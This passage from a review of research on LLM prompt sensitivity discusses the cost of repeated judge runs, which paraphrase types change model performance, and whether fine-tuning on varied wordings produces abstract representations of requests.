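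Running a judge five times is expensive, so they also trained a classifier to predict, from the judge's prompt and the item to be graded, whether the first score will match the consensus. It correctly identified 69 per cent of the cases where the first score matched and 85 per cent of those where it didn't. The first figure fell to 66 per cent for a family of judge prompts absent from the classifier's training.

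Subasic and colleagues report that this cuts the average number of runs from five to 1.99. However, their calculation applies the 69 per cent to all cases, although it holds only for those where the first score is enough. For scores on a scale, they report that the original prompt's score matched the consensus just 44 per cent of the time. Using that share with their other figures gives an average of about three runs, a reduction of 40 per cent instead of 60. For yes-or-no grading, where the first score nearly always matches the consensus, two runs is about right.

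They also acknowledge that the improvement may come partly from judging the same item several times, whatever the wording. A fair comparison would run one prompt five times with some randomness and average those scores.

### Which changes of wording help

A user can also look for a wording that works well and keep to it. In the largest study of this, *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 to reword the instructions for each of 120 tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarisation, in 26 ways. These fall into six groups, including changes to vocabulary, syntax and morphology (the forms of words). The researchers tested the reworded prompts on five models: two sizes of Llama 3, Command R+, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 7B.

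Changes of vocabulary had a median gain of 1.26 per cent, and changes of syntax had nearly the same, at 1.19 per cent. Wahle's thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, explains that the median gain counts only the rewordings that beat the original prompt. It therefore shows how much a successful change helps, not what a user should expect from trying one. Across all types of change, the median loss was 0.87 per cent.

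Some results for particular tasks were much larger, but they didn't carry over between models. Changing the forms of words in summarisation prompts improved Command R+ by 23.6 per cent and made Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B about 16 per cent worse. Wahle and colleagues found no type of change that helped consistently across tasks. Prompt length and the number of changed words had almost no correlation with performance.

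Some of the changes altered the prompt's meaning. One successful rewording replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the allowed answers, which would help a person too. The GPT-3.5 paraphraser also sometimes produced a different type of change from the one requested, so the comparison between types is less reliable.

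*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) concludes from 132,000 prompt variants that technical terms and explicit instructions make output steadier. A program that rewrote prompts along these lines reduced the variation in code-generation performance by up to 40.7 per cent. The study attributes this to reduced ambiguity. If so, the rewritten prompt makes a clearer request rather than just rewording the original one.

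### Abstraction or more examples

When training on varied wordings makes a model's answers steadier, there are at least two possible reasons. The model may have learned to represent different wordings of a request in the same way, or it may have learned to respond to more kinds of wording separately.

Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving a whole kind of rewording out of training. They could fine-tune one model on synonyms and passives, and another on the same examples in a single wording, then test both on clefts such as "It is the length of the river that I want to know". The first model should keep its advantage on clefts if it has learned a more abstract representation, but have little advantage if it has only learned particular kinds of wording. Even if the advantage remained, researchers would need to check the hidden states, because the model might have improved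 in some other way, such as giving answers in the right format.

Researchers have run parts of this test. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) made older text classifiers more robust by training them on sentences with altered syntax, but showed this only for the syntactic patterns its generator used. Seleznyov and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on new combinations of familiar formatting choices and saw little change, but they point out that the fine-tuning had barely made the models steadier in the first place.

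*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models to answer consistently across some prompt formats and tested them on five others. On three related datasets with 15 formats each, it compared training on five formats with training on ten. Training on ten improved results on two datasets and slightly reduced them on the third. The study also reports gains from training on all 15, but that set includes the five test formats, so those gains don't measure performance on unfamiliar ones. The other results suggest that the training transfers somewhat to new formats, though a new format isn't necessarily a new kind of rewording.

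The design of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) is closer to what the test requires. It studies robots that follow written instructions, and reserves one type of paraphrase, conversational requests, for a transfer test. By an automatic measure of similarity, these requests are further from the training instructions than any other type of paraphrase in the study. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) instead fine-tunes on a single instruction and tests on unseen paraphrases, so any gain in steadiness couldn't come from having seen more wordings.

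Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for a common mechanism behind steadier behaviour in 50 open models. They split a model's output score into contributions from individual words and combinations of words, then measured how much these contributions changed when the prompt changed slightly. Fine-tuning, larger size and solved examples in the prompt all tended to stabilise the contributions involving few words. But this analysis describes how the output depends on the input, and both explanations could produce the same pattern.

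The most direct evidence about representations comes from Sadrieh and Štefánik, who tested whether CoIN and PPCL work as their designers intended. CoIN is meant to make hidden states more similar for equivalent prompts than for different ones. At the answer tokens, where the training applies, this difference in similarity was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.06 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, before any answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less in the Qwen models, and in the Llama models it did worse than the best of the simple schedules. CoIN had therefore hardly taught the models to group equivalent prompts before they had the answers.

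PPCL's results were similar. In the Llama models, it produced the closest agreement between templates on held-out data from the training tasks, but it lost this advantage on new tasks. Neither method seems to have produced a general representation of what a prompt asks for in models of up to eight billion parameters, though models trained on far more varied instructions could still have one. Steadier answers on familiar tasks are therefore poor evidence of such a representation.
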